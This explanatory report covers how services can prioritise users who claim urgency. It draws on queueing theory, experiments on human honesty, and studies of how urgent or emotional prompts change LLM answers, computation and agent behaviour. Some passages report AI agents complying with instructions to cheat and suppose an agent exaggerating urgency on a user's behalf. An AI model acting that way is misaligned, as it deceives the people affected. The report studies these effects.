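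The general principle is the *cμ rule*, which is to serve first whoever has the highest waiting cost per unit of service time. Here *c* is the cost of waiting for a given time, and *μ* is 1 divided by the average service time. The urgent request scores 10/20, or 0.5, and the routine one 2/2, or 1, so the routine one goes first. Elmachtoub and colleagues credit Cox and Smith with proving in 1961 that the rule is best for a queue like this one.

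A service can use its own records to estimate how long requests take, but the rule also requires each user's true waiting cost, which usually only the user knows. An intensity claim is a report of that cost, and overstating it raises the user's score. Asking for extra care lowers the score because it lengthens the service time. A user who writes "this is urgent, please take extra care" therefore gives the server reasons to move her both forward and back in the queue.

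### Choosing effort and order together

The cμ rule takes the service time as given, but an AI system can often choose how long to work. Elmachtoub and colleagues study a server that chooses both how much effort each user gets and who goes first. The goal is to maximise the total value of the answers minus the total cost of waiting. Users differ only in how much they mind waiting, and the simplest version has two groups, called impatient and patient.

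In this version, the value of an answer rises in proportion to the effort spent on it. A planner who knows which group each user belongs to turns impatient users away if their waiting cost is above a cutoff. For example, if effort is worth 2 per minute and waiting costs patient users 0.6 per minute, the cutoff is about 1.1 per minute. Below the cutoff, the planner serves both groups, with impatient users first unless there are enough patient users to justify putting them first instead.

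This last result follows from the cμ rule, though it seems backwards. Long answers for a large group would hold up the queue, so the planner gives the many patient users short answers and the few impatient users long ones. Suppose the penalty per minute of waiting is 0.49 for patient users and 0.51 for impatient users, and their answers take 2 and 20 minutes respectively. Dividing each penalty by the answer time gives patient users a score of about 0.25 and impatient users about 0.03, so the short answers should go first.

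If the server does not know who is impatient, it could offer a menu of options, each with a certain amount of effort, an expected wait and a price, and let users choose. The plan above would work only if patient users chose the option with the shorter wait. But both groups value effort equally and differ only in how much they dislike waiting. If the shorter wait is worth its price to a patient user, it is worth even more to an impatient one, who will choose it too. Whatever the prices, an incentive-compatible menu must give impatient users a wait at least as short as everyone else's, so the best menu never puts patient users first.

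How much value this loses depends on the mix of users. With waiting costs of 0.51 and 0.49 and effort worth 2 per minute, the best menu loses nothing when the groups are equal in size. It loses 3.7% when there are two patient users for each impatient one, and 16.2% when there are 32. The problem can disappear when the groups' waiting costs differ more. With waiting costs of 0.60 and 0.40 and nine patient users for each impatient one, the planner would put the impatient users first anyway.

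Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, when value rises in proportion to effort, the best menu achieves at least 75% of what the fully informed planner could. The loss is closest to 25% when impatient users are very rare. The planner can still gain by giving these users long, slow answers, but the best menu gives them almost nothing.

They then replaced the proportional values with data from a coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted each of the 113 software tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark four times at each of five levels of reasoning effort. The researchers used the share of successful attempts as the value of an answer and the cost of an attempt as a stand-in for the time it took.

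| Reasoning effort | Tasks solved | Average time (all attempts = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 45.4% | 0.28 |
| Medium | 61.1% | 0.48 |
| High | 69.2% | 0.89 |
| Extra high | 70.6% | 1.21 |
| Maximum | 72.3% | 2.15 |

Going from low to medium effort gains almost 16 percentage points for little extra time, while going from high to maximum gains 3 points and takes more than twice as long. On a busy system, a user who insists on maximum effort may be taking a lot from other users for a small improvement.

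In a simulated queue based on these data, the best menu lost as much as 53.4% of the planner's value. The 75% guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that value rises in proportion to effort and that the server can set effort as low as it likes and interrupt requests. In the simulation, extra effort has diminishing returns, there are only five effort levels, and the server has to finish each request it starts.

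The fixed levels matter most when demand is high. At an arrival rate of 3.8 requests per average attempt time, giving everyone low effort would need about 105% of the server's capacity, so the server has to turn some users away. Three quarters of the users are impatient, and the planner does best by serving only them, which yields a total value of 1.215. A menu can't do this, because any offer that attracts impatient users attracts patient ones even more. The best menu instead has prices that only patient users will accept, so a quarter of the users are served and the total value is 0.573, 53% below the planner's.

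Most of that loss therefore comes from the choice of whom to serve. The researchers then held the arrival rate at 2.5 and varied the mix of users. The planner again put patient users first once they were a large enough majority, but the best menu never lost more than 3.3%.

Distinguishing more finely among users removes the loss. Elmachtoub and colleagues repeated the calculation at the arrival rate of 3.8, adding small differences in impatience within each group and letting the server treat each of 40 types separately. The server then served all the patient users and the least impatient 80% of the others. The total value was 1.336, more than the planner achieved with two groups, and a menu of prices could produce the same result. In the original two-group model, choosing each user's level of effort partly at random also removes the loss.

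With many types of user, the best plan serves more impatient users earlier and spends less effort on their answers. This result assumes that everyone values a good answer equally. Elmachtoub and colleagues contrast their model with one by Abdolmaleki, Duenyas and Kapuscinski, in which answers are worth more to some users than to others. In that model, more valuable jobs get more computation and wait at least as long as less valuable ones.

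The wait for a deeper answer can sometimes sort users by patience without any charge, as it did for the user alone with an assistant. In the coding simulation, an impatient user would give up 3 percentage points of success to avoid waiting the length of an average attempt, and a patient user would give up 2.25. Medium effort adds 15.7 points over low effort, so an impatient user will accept an extra wait of up to 5.2 average attempts for it, and a patient user up to 7.0. If the extra wait is 6 attempts, impatient users do best with low effort and patient users with medium, and nobody gains by overstating her urgency. But if the queue is short and the extra wait is only 2 attempts, both will choose medium effort. The server would then have to delay the deeper answers on purpose or charge for them to keep the two groups apart.

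## Experiments on people who can overstate their need

The calculations so far assume that users overstate their need whenever it benefits them. Under that assumption, if users can claim urgency without paying or waiting, a service learns nothing from their claims on a single early slot. In experiments, many people are more honest. If enough users are honest, a service can learn something from such claims and may not need prices or deliberate delays to sort users by urgency.

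### How much people lie when nobody can check

In a common experiment on lying, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers earn more money. Researchers can't prove that any one person lied, but they know what an honest group would report on average. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. People gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a maximum payment of $1, honest reports would earn about 50 cents on average, and participants earned 62 cents. The pattern held when the stakes were 500 times higher and when people made up to 50 reports.

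To find out why, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn with two possible outcomes, one of which paid more. When the researchers raised the share of high-paying outcomes from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have drawn the high-paying outcome is less suspicious when that outcome is common. In another experiment, people lied less when they made the draw on a computer that let the researchers see the true result. The researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

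If this is also true of urgency, false claims may be more tempting in a service where most requests really are urgent, because one more claim doesn't stand out.

Lying about a die roll usually costs only the experimenter, whereas lying to move up a queue delays other users. In almost a dozen of the studies, the money came from another participant, and people behaved much the same. But *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) cites a finding that people lied less when their own gain was small relative to the other person's loss. That is often the case when a user with a routine request moves ahead of one with an urgent request.

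### Two people and one early appointment

Thami (2025), in *Truth-Telling in a Priority Pricing Mechanism*, tested a situation very close to the earlier example of two people who want the same slot. The experiment had 696 online participants in the United States and was pre-registered, meaning that Thami published the hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

Participants were paired, and both tried to book a doctor's appointment. One slot was immediate and the other was the next day. The immediate slot paid $10 to an urgent participant and $3 to a non-urgent one, and the later slot paid half as much. (Non-urgent participants received another $7 whichever slot they got, so the two roles paid similar amounts.) Participants knew that one person in four was urgent, and everyone decided whether to claim urgency in each role. If only one of the pair claimed urgency, that person got the immediate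 slot. Otherwise, it was assigned at random.

When claiming urgency was free, 96% of urgent participants and 49% of non-urgent ones claimed it. In a second group, where claiming urgency cost 75 cents, 93% of urgent participants and 27% of non-urgent ones did so. Lund University's summary of the study gives "around 46%" instead of 49%, but the paper's tables support the higher figure.

These claims are inflated but still informative. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, 200 of them urgent, and everyone with an urgent request says so. If 49% of the other 800 users also claim urgency, the service receives 592 claims, of which 200 are true. A claim raises the chance that a request is urgent from 20% to 34%, or to 35% using the 46% figure. If 27% overstate their need, the chance is 48%.

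The result depends on how common real urgency is:

| Share of requests that are urgent | Chance that a claim is true, if claims are free | Chance that a claim is true, with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 34% | 48% |
| 50% | 67% | 79% |

When only one request in twenty is urgent and claiming urgency is free, nine out of ten claims of urgency are false. That estimate may be too high, since people in the urn experiment lied less when the high-paying outcome was rare.

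A user who says there is no hurry is much easier to believe. If 20% of all requests are urgent and 4% of urgent users fail to claim urgency, as in the free condition, then fewer than 2% of the requests without a claim are urgent. But a service that never looked at these requests would still miss about seven urgent cases in every thousand.

Trusting users' claims of urgency can reduce the harm from waiting even when some claims are inflated. In the earlier example of a busy queue where half of all requests are urgent, the average harm was 30 when the server took requests in order of arrival and 16.7 when it put urgent ones first. If the server trusts all claims and 49% of routine users lie, the average is 19.9, so the honour policy achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement.

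Much of the delay caused by lying falls on honest routine users. They now average 12.4 minutes from arrival to completion, compared with 2.5 minutes for those who lie. If everyone were honest, all routine users would average 8.3 minutes.

### How a fee can harm honest people in need

Thami told participants in the fee condition that honesty would maximise their expected payoff, but more than a quarter of non-urgent participants still claimed urgency. Thami suggests further research into why they didn't respond to the fee. One possible explanation is that they lost nothing on average by lying. A false claim raised a person's chance of getting the early slot by one half, whatever the other person said, and the early slot was worth $1.50 more to a non-urgent participant. The average gain from lying was therefore 75 cents, equal to the fee. A slightly higher fee might have deterred more of them.

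The fee also takes money from people who truthfully report an urgent need, so whether it makes users better off overall depends on how many people would lie without it. When an urgent participant meets a liar, each has an even chance of getting the early slot. If the fee stops the lie, the urgent participant gains $2.50 on average and the other loses 75 cents, so their combined payoff rises by $1.75. But urgent participants pay 75 cents whoever they meet. The fee is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a liar exceeds 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

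In the free condition, three quarters of the people were non-urgent and 49% of those lied, so the chance that a given person was overstating their need was about 37%. A fee that eliminated lying would still have left participants slightly worse off, with an average of $7.41 per pair instead of $7.46.

The actual fee did worse because many people paid it and lied anyway. At the observed rates, the drop in false claims was worth a little over 40 cents on average to an honest urgent participant, who paid a 75-cent fee. The better allocation raised the value of each pair's appointments by about 12 cents, but the pair paid an average of 65 cents in fees.

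These comparisons count the fees as a loss to users. If a service returned the money or used it to hire more staff, users could be better off overall. Thami also proves that, if everyone responds to the fee as intended, it leaves users better off than a flat charge that raises the same amount.

### When to trust claims, and when to upgrade honest people

A service that doesn't want to charge users can still decide how much priority to give those who claim to need it. *On Customer (Dis-)Honesty in Unobservable Queues* (Estrada Rodriguez, Ibrahim and Zhan, 2025) studies this choice with a mathematical model and controlled experiments. In the model, customers say whether they deserve priority, and nobody can verify their claims. A manager decides how to treat the claims, aiming to minimise the total harm from delay. Customers dislike both waiting and lying.

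The experiments confirmed that people bear such a cost. They also showed that misreporting depended on the scheduling parameters, the settings of the rule that turns claims into priority, and not on changes in waiting times. This is surprising because a longer wait gives people more reason to lie. If the finding holds in real services, a busy day won't necessarily bring more false claims, but a change in the rule might.

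*Unexpected waiting corrupts* (2024) found that waiting can make people less honest. Passengers who had been waiting rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. An expected wait of 100 minutes raised the average report by one dot, and so did an unexpected wait of 25 minutes. The researchers suggest that people seek compensation after a wait. These passengers had already waited and were lying for money, whereas customers in the queue experiments could lie to avoid a wait, so both findings could be right. The passenger study also used naturally occurring delays, which the researchers argue were close to random.

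Estrada Rodriguez and colleagues found that an honour policy is sometimes the best rule, even though some people lie. The example of 1,000 requests shows how this can happen. When claims are free, 34% of the people who claim urgency really are urgent. If waiting costs 10 per minute for urgent users and 2 for the others, the average is 4.7 for people who claim urgency and about 2.1 for everyone else. If all requests take equally long, the cμ rule serves people who claim urgency first, although about two thirds of them are exaggerating.

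Under other conditions, the best rule is an upgrading policy, which gives priority to some of the people who admit they don't need it. This departs from the cμ rule because it moves forward people who are known to lose little by waiting. But it gives honest people some chance of priority, so they have less to gain by lying.

Suppose 20 of 100 users are urgent and 40 of the other 80 falsely claim to be. The priority queue contains 60 people. If the manager upgrades one in ten of those who admit they aren't urgent, and nobody changes their behaviour, the queue grows to 64. But if ten of the liars become honest, 50 people admit they aren't urgent, and five of them get an upgrade. The priority queue shrinks to 55, so urgent users compete with fewer people. In this example, the policy helps urgent users if it persuades at least five of the 40 liars to tell the truth.

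A service that checks claims also has to decide how much dishonesty to tolerate. *Priority queueing systems with deceptive customers*, a University of Luxembourg seminar abstract, describes a model in which a service inspects customers at random. In that model, eliminating dishonesty entirely is not always the best policy, even when inspections are free.

### Beliefs, repeated visits and larger stakes

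A user's honesty may also depend on what she expects from others. In the last part of the experiment, Thami told participants that they would join a group of ten. Some could earn a bonus from their next decision only if nine of the ten had been honest in an earlier task, and others only if nine had been dishonest. Each participant therefore had a reason to decide as if the group met the condition for her bonus.

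With the fee, 18% of non-urgent participants overstated their need when they had to imagine an honest group, and 35% did when they had to imagine a dishonest one. Without the fee, the figures were 40% and 46%. The effect of beliefs looks larger with the fee, but the statistical evidence for this difference is mixed.

Self-interest can't explain the effect, because a false claim brought the same average gain whatever the other person did. People may dislike being the only honest one, or feel less guilty about lying to a liar. The instructions may also have suggested what behaviour the researcher expected. Abeler and colleagues shifted participants' beliefs about other people's reports by more than 20 percentage points and found no significant effect on lying, though their participants weren't competing with anyone.

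If beliefs do matter, honesty could decline over time in a service that accepts users' claims unchecked. A routine user who keeps seeing others move ahead of her may conclude that everyone exaggerates and start doing it too. Thami's survey took about 12 minutes, too short to show whether this happens. The die-roll studies with up to 50 repetitions suggest that people don't come to lie more through habit alone, but a person's payment in them did not depend on what others reported.

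The stakes were also small. A non-urgent participant could gain an average of 75 cents by lying, whereas a patient with a painful knee might avoid weeks of discomfort. In die-roll studies, larger payments had little effect on lying, but those studies involved only money. There is slight evidence that the size of the gain matters in a queue. In a pilot study with 100 people, Thami made the appointment less valuable to non-urgent participants. When there was a fee, 11% of them overstated their need, compared with 20% and 28% in two other pilots. Each of these percentages comes from only about 50 people.

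Participants in an experiment also know whether they are urgent, because the researcher tells them. Outside the experiment, a worried patient or an employee with a difficult manager may sincerely believe that an ordinary request is urgent, so reluctance to lie wouldn't restrain them. Participants who cared about looking honest may also have lied less than they would in a service where lies are never discovered, because Thami could see who was lying.

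### Making an exaggeration an explicit lie

Many request forms offer a menu of priorities without defining them, so a user who selects "high" for a routine request has exaggerated without clearly saying anything false.

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, tested how much this matters in an experiment with 159 people. In each group of three, two people played workers, each either a beginner or an expert, and the third assigned their tasks and pay. The third person earned more when the workers' choices revealed their true levels. Beginners did better when both workers acted as experts than when both were honest.

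In one version, workers typed neutral labels such as "Option A". In another, with the same payoffs, they typed "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". Beginners chose the false option 80% of the time when the labels were neutral and 35% when choosing it meant typing an explicit lie. In the neutral version, 16 of 24 workers chose the expert option in all ten rounds, compared with 4 of 24 in the explicit version.

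The researchers also tried adding a third option, which reduced the strategic incentive to lie. With neutral labels, this reduced false choices by only about 12 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The wording had a much larger effect than the change in incentives.

The effect could be smaller in a queue, because a beginner's false claim in this experiment helped the other worker, not the beginner who made it. Two beginners both gained only if both lied. In Thami's experiment, where people had to state their type and gained personally by lying, 49% still lied when lying was free.

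Even so, changing the wording takes very little effort. A form could replace "high priority" with a statement such as "I will miss a deadline today if I don't get an answer", which is clearly true or false. Claims like "this is really important to me" are harder to make explicit, because almost anyone can say them without feeling dishonest.

### Lying to machines and through them

Most of this evidence comes from people who knew that researchers or other participants would receive their answers. A user who describes her need to an AI system may feel less observed. In two experiments with 848 people, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (*Honesty in the digital age*) found that participants cheated about three times more when they interacted with a machine than with a person. Dishonest participants also preferred to deal with the machine when they had an opportunity to cheat. The researchers attribute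 these results to people's concerns about how others see them.

If this holds for requests to an AI system, replacing a receptionist with an automated form could make claims less reliable even if the rules stay the same. If both were available, dishonest users could choose the form. But the experiments date from 2020 or earlier, and people may feel more observed by an assistant that remembers them and asks questions. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than they did alone, provided it signalled awareness of the situation, even when it couldn't intervene.

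People may also have an AI agent make the request for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 people a die-roll task in which each report earned between one and six cents. When people reported the results themselves, 95% were completely honest. Other participants had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

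| How people gave instructions | Share who asked for complete honesty |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each die roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, had similar results. Vague instructions seem to make cheating easier because people don't have to say what they want the machine to do. The 15% figure may exaggerate how many people wanted to cheat, since anyone who moved the dial even slightly away from accuracy counted as dishonest.

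Ordinary written instructions produced less cheating than the dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though complying paid more, but the AI agents overwhelmingly complied. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much older than today's best models, so current refusal rates could be quite different. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it.

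An instruction such as "get me the earliest appointment you can" is like setting the dial towards profit. The agent may describe a routine problem as urgent even though the user never asked it to lie, and she may never see what it wrote. Her own reluctance to lie would then do little to prevent the exaggeration.

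## Experiments on models given one user's stated urgency

In a private chat, a model could respond to a false claim of urgency in three ways. It might do more computation, by reasoning for longer or rechecking its work. It might give a different answer with the same amount of computation. Or it might only change its tone, for example by adding a sentence of sympathy. Only extra computation uses capacity that other users share, but most experiments have measured accuracy instead.

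### Telling a model that the answer matters

*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds one of eleven phrases to the end of a request. Some phrases stated the stakes ("This is very important to my career"), some expressed doubt ("Are you sure?") and others offered encouragement. The researchers tested the phrases on six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the Instruction Induction tasks and 115% on the BIG-Bench tasks.

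The average scores show much smaller gains:

| Tasks | Original request | Average of the eleven phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples given | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples given | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

Scores vary by chance, so picking the best of eleven phrases after seeing the results would show a gain even if none of the phrases had any effect. The BIG-Bench scores, on which 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, also start close to zero, so small changes look large as percentages. When the original requests were written by a program instead of by people, the average phrase more than doubled the score, but only from 2.39 to 5.20.

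A higher score doesn't always mean a more useful answer. On a test of truthfulness, the phrase about the user's career raised the share of the Vicuna model's answers that were true from 77% to 97%, but the share that contained any useful information fell from 32% to zero.

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test on five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, using 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. Each model answered each question 25 times with each of nine prompts. One prompt was the plain question, and the others added the phrase about the user's career, a threat, an offer of money or a similar appeal.

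The average effects were small. On the science questions, five of the 40 comparisons with the plain question were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The career phrase changed one model's accuracy by 4 percentage points. On the engineering questions, ten comparisons were significant, but some of these were sharp drops caused by the model responding to a fictional email in the prompt instead of answering the question.

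Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, rising by as much as 36 points and falling by as much as 35. Some of this is probably luck. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers will differ by 36 points or more once or twice in a hundred comparisons, and the study included thousands. The researchers found no way to predict which questions a given phrase would help, so a user couldn't exploit these differences.

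Stronger wording doesn't seem to help either. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting emotional sentences before questions from six standard tests. On medical exam questions, it compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for five other emotions. Accuracy stayed close to its original level. Effects were larger on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently improved the answers. Training a separate program to choose an emotion for each question produced more reliable gains, but an ordinary user could not do this by intuition.

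Research on politeness has produced conflicting results. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, but the test had only 50 questions, so the gap is equivalent to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts generally did worse, but that the differences were much smaller when results were combined across subjects. *No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) found that politeness improved responses by up to 11%, depending on the language and the model.

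### Threats and deadlines

Some people express urgency by putting pressure on the model. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models, using 1,055 programming puzzles and 485 faults from real software projects. One prompt told the model that it was being watched and would face "very negative consequences" if it did the work badly. With this prompt, the models' code for the puzzles was correct slightly less often and triggered slightly more security warnings. On the real faults, the prompt had no significant effect on either measure.

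Deaconu and colleagues describe this as a result about urgency, but the prompt contained threats and no deadline. Another of their prompts, which was closer to an intensity claim, described repairing the software as "critical for ensuring system stability and functionality". It had no significant effect on whether the repair worked.

A blog post, *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*, reports an informal test of a stated deadline. The author gave Claude three programming tasks. Some prompts began "URGENT" and mentioned a customer demonstration the next morning, while others told the model to take its time and build the program well. Another instance of the model scored the results without seeing the prompt's wording. On one task, Claude Sonnet's average score was 6.67 out of 10 with the deadline and 7.60 without it. On another, the deadline version scored higher, 8.22 to 7.75.

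The work took about 100 to 200 seconds whether the prompt mentioned the deadline or told the model to take days. The model's own time estimates were much longer, at 8 to 15 minutes with the deadline and 25 to 45 minutes without one. The evidence is weak because each version had only eight to ten attempts per task. The comparison prompt also asked for good work, so the deadline prompt's lower score on the first task might be due to the lack of that request rather than the deadline.

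Urgency can still change a model's decisions. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of AI agents negotiating under a time limit closed more deals when each turn included a reminder to act with urgency than when it included a countdown. If a model treats "urgent" as meaning "finish soon", a user's claim of urgency may even reduce the work it does.

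### Asking for more work

Explicit instructions to work harder have a clearer effect on computation. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, measured how many tokens models spent on reasoning. The researchers, who work at a company called PointFive, published their hypotheses in advance. They gave six large open models 24 small programming tasks and changed only the wording of the request:

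| Wording added to the request | Reasoning tokens (original request = 1) |
|---|---|
| Develop several approaches and compare them | 2.4 to 7.4 |
| Think very deeply and verify repeatedly | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Be absolutely confident and check again | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| The same task restated | about 1.0 |
| Unrelated background about the organisation | 1.03 |

None of these additions made success more likely. When told to think deeply, the models wrote about twice as much reasoning but did not consider more hypotheses or collect noticeably more evidence. When told to be absolutely confident, they repeated checks that had already succeeded, and one model reran a passing set of tests six times.

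Models completed more than 95% of the tasks without any added wording, so there was little room for improvement. Extra work might help more on harder problems. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers inserted "Wait, let's check everything again" into models' reasoning on difficult mathematics problems, and the models reasoned for longer and gave more accurate answers. But *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) found that asking a chemistry model to think more did not improve its accuracy on 5,000 reactions.

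Weinberger and Hozez didn't test a bare claim such as "this is important to me". Their results suggest that the work an instruction asks for matters more than the length of the message. "Please take extra care" might therefore lead to more computation even if "this is urgent" does not. A long explanation of why a request matters could reduce computation, since *Reasoning Shift* found that models reasoned less about a problem when it came with a long input.

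Even when one user gets more computation, others may lose very little. On the cluster described earlier, with 64 requests in a full batch, 1,000 extra tokens for one user delay the other 63 requests by less than 4 seconds in total.

The software that runs the model often affects how much work the model does more than the user's wording does. Weinberger and Hozez found that the same models cost 5 to 30 times as much per completed task in one coding program as in another. In a third program, which used a high level of reasoning by default, adjusting that level cut the cost of running Claude Sonnet 5 by about 75%, and all 15 attempts still succeeded. An operator can therefore limit how much work the model does in response to a user's plea.

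### Different advice and a different tone

Wording can also change a model's answer when the facts stay the same. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical advice by altering the style of patients' messages but keeping the clinical information. The changes included typing errors, extra spaces, informal grammar and dramatic language. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported that the study used nine kinds of change and more than 6,700 clinical scenarios.

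The researchers asked four models whether each patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. MIT News reports that the recommendations were inconsistent across versions of the same case. AONL's *Slang, typos can cause AI to give incorrect health assessments* (2025), a summary from an American association of nurse leaders, says that the changes made models more likely to recommend self-care, and that women were more likely to be wrongly told not to seek care. This finding covers several kinds of change, so it doesn't show the effect of dramatic language alone. But a patient who exaggerates can't assume the model will recommend more care.

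*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in style altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), GPT-4o correctly judged whether a patient needed a visit in 95% of ordinary cases and 74% of cases written in colourful language. The two groups contained different cases, which may explain part of the gap. MedGemma, a medical model, was much less affected and sometimes did better with the changed wording.

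More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to wording. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that emotional content changed the decisions of Qwen3 models more when their thinking mode was on.

A changed recommendation can affect other people even if the model does no extra work. If dramatic wording leads an assistant to send someone to a clinic, that person may take an appointment that another patient needed more.

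Changes in tone take very little computing time. Deaconu and colleagues read 350 responses and found that requests phrased as a favour from a friend more often received friendly replies. A sympathetic sentence of 20 tokens would take about a third of a second to write on the cluster above. A polite prompt may even shorten the reply, by about 14 tokens according to an estimate in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025).

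In one of Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 wrote "generally" and "may even be" in response to the original question, but "completely" and "will not" when the prompt included a phrase about the question's importance. They suggest that stressing the stakes may have encouraged more definite language. A user who says that an answer matters to her career could therefore be misled by one that sounds more certain but is no more reliable.

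### Who pays for an exaggeration

A user who exaggerates in a private chat mostly uses up her own time and allowance, or the provider's money. Major providers charge software developers for reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible text, according to *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026). If an instruction to think deeply raises a request from 1,000 reasoning tokens to 2,200, the developer pays more than twice as much for the reasoning.

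A user therefore has little reason to ask for more work than she wants, but she may not know how much work she is getting. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes a study in which many users took a pause as a sign that the system was thinking and assumed it had taken more care. If the delay is caused by busy servers, a user who wrote "this is really important" could still conclude that her plea had worked and keep adding it to later requests.

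These experiments also used a model chosen in advance. A claim of urgency might have more influence in a service that selects the model automatically, as ChatGPT's router does.

Small exaggerations by millions of people could add up, but only if they cause extra computation. Instructions to think harder could have this effect. Suppose one user in twenty adds such an instruction and it multiplies the work on her request by 2.2. The total work then rises by 6%. In the single-server queue described earlier, that is enough to more than double the average time to an answer if the load starts at 90%.

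At quiet times, or on a large service with spare machines, the same increase would barely delay anyone. At busy times, the provider could reduce the effort spent on every request until the load fell, without working out whose request was really important.

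## Experiments on agents that serve several people at once

Unlike a private assistant, a team's agent may serve colleagues in the same conversation who want opposite things. If the agent gives way to whoever writes "this is urgent", the other colleague loses something, even when the provider has plenty of spare computing power.

### What colleagues share

According to Anthropic's *Work with Claude Tag*, anyone in a Slack channel can instruct Claude Tag unless the organisation limits access to its own Claude users or, on the Enterprise plan, to people with certain roles. Anthropic says Claude can read an excluded colleague's reply in someone else's thread as context but does not act on it. Builders of OpenAI workspace agents can keep an agent private, share it by link or publish it in the organisation's directory.

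A personal assistant can use its owner's permissions, but a shared agent has no single owner. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* concludes that when several people are steering an agent, no one person's permissions would always be the right choice. In channels, Claude therefore has its own accounts, which an administrator sets up, although it can also use a member's personal connections for that member's requests. In Slack, OpenAI's agents generally use connections that belong to the agent or that its builder configured. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, this is because Slack can't pause the work to let each user log in.

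These rules determine what the agent can reach and who may ask. They don't determine whose request matters more when two permitted people disagree.

Colleagues can disagree about how the agent should write. Claude can remember standing instructions for a whole channel, and Anthropic's two examples are to always format reports as a table and to keep replies to three sentences unless someone asks for detail. If different colleagues gave these instructions, Claude could have trouble following both in its next report.

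*Multi-client steering* describes how colleagues in one thread share an agent's work in software from Vectara, which sells tools for building agents. The software keeps one ordered list of events for each session, with no separate queue for each user and no record of whose turn it is. A user can redirect the agent mid-task or cancel the task, so one colleague could stop work that another had asked for.

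Separate threads avoid this problem, but colleagues can still want incompatible results. Suppose one engineer asks the agent to remove a feature from the payment page and another asks it to extend the same feature. Two copies of the agent can write both versions, but only one can go into the main codebase. More copies of the agent would only produce more proposals for people to read.

Sharing an agent is easier when colleagues want different things at different times. In an example from a summary of a 2026 AI Engineer conference talk, a product manager asks Claude for a first version of a feature, a designer joins the conversation to steer revisions, and an engineer finishes the work. According to the summary, the social rules for steering a shared session are still developing. One speaker, Shihipar, thinks working in public leads people to write more deliberate requests because their peers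 can see the vague ones.

### When colleagues' requests conflict

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of simulated office tasks. The benchmark sets in advance how much weight each user's interests get, so it tests whether a model follows a stated rule, not whether it can work out a fair one.

In the first task, between two and ten people send requests, each with an authority level from 1 for an intern to 10 for a top executive. The agent's instructions are to side with the person with more authority in any conflict and otherwise satisfy everyone. One part of the task tests which requests the agent accepts. Another uses simple programs to check whether it carries them out correctly, such as by keeping to a word limit.

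In the second task, the agent guards information that only some people may see. In the third, it must find a meeting time that suits every required person, all of whom count equally. The agent is given everyone's availability at the start in half of the meeting cases and has to ask for it in the rest.

| Score out of 100 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
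| Choosing which requests to accept | 96.9 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 89.0 |
| Carrying out requests | 93.1 | 89.3 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Keeping information from unauthorised people | 91.1 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Giving information to authorised people | 84.1 | 60.4 | 73.9 | 92.9 |
| Arranging a meeting | 69.4 | 68.5 | 64.8 | 80.1 |

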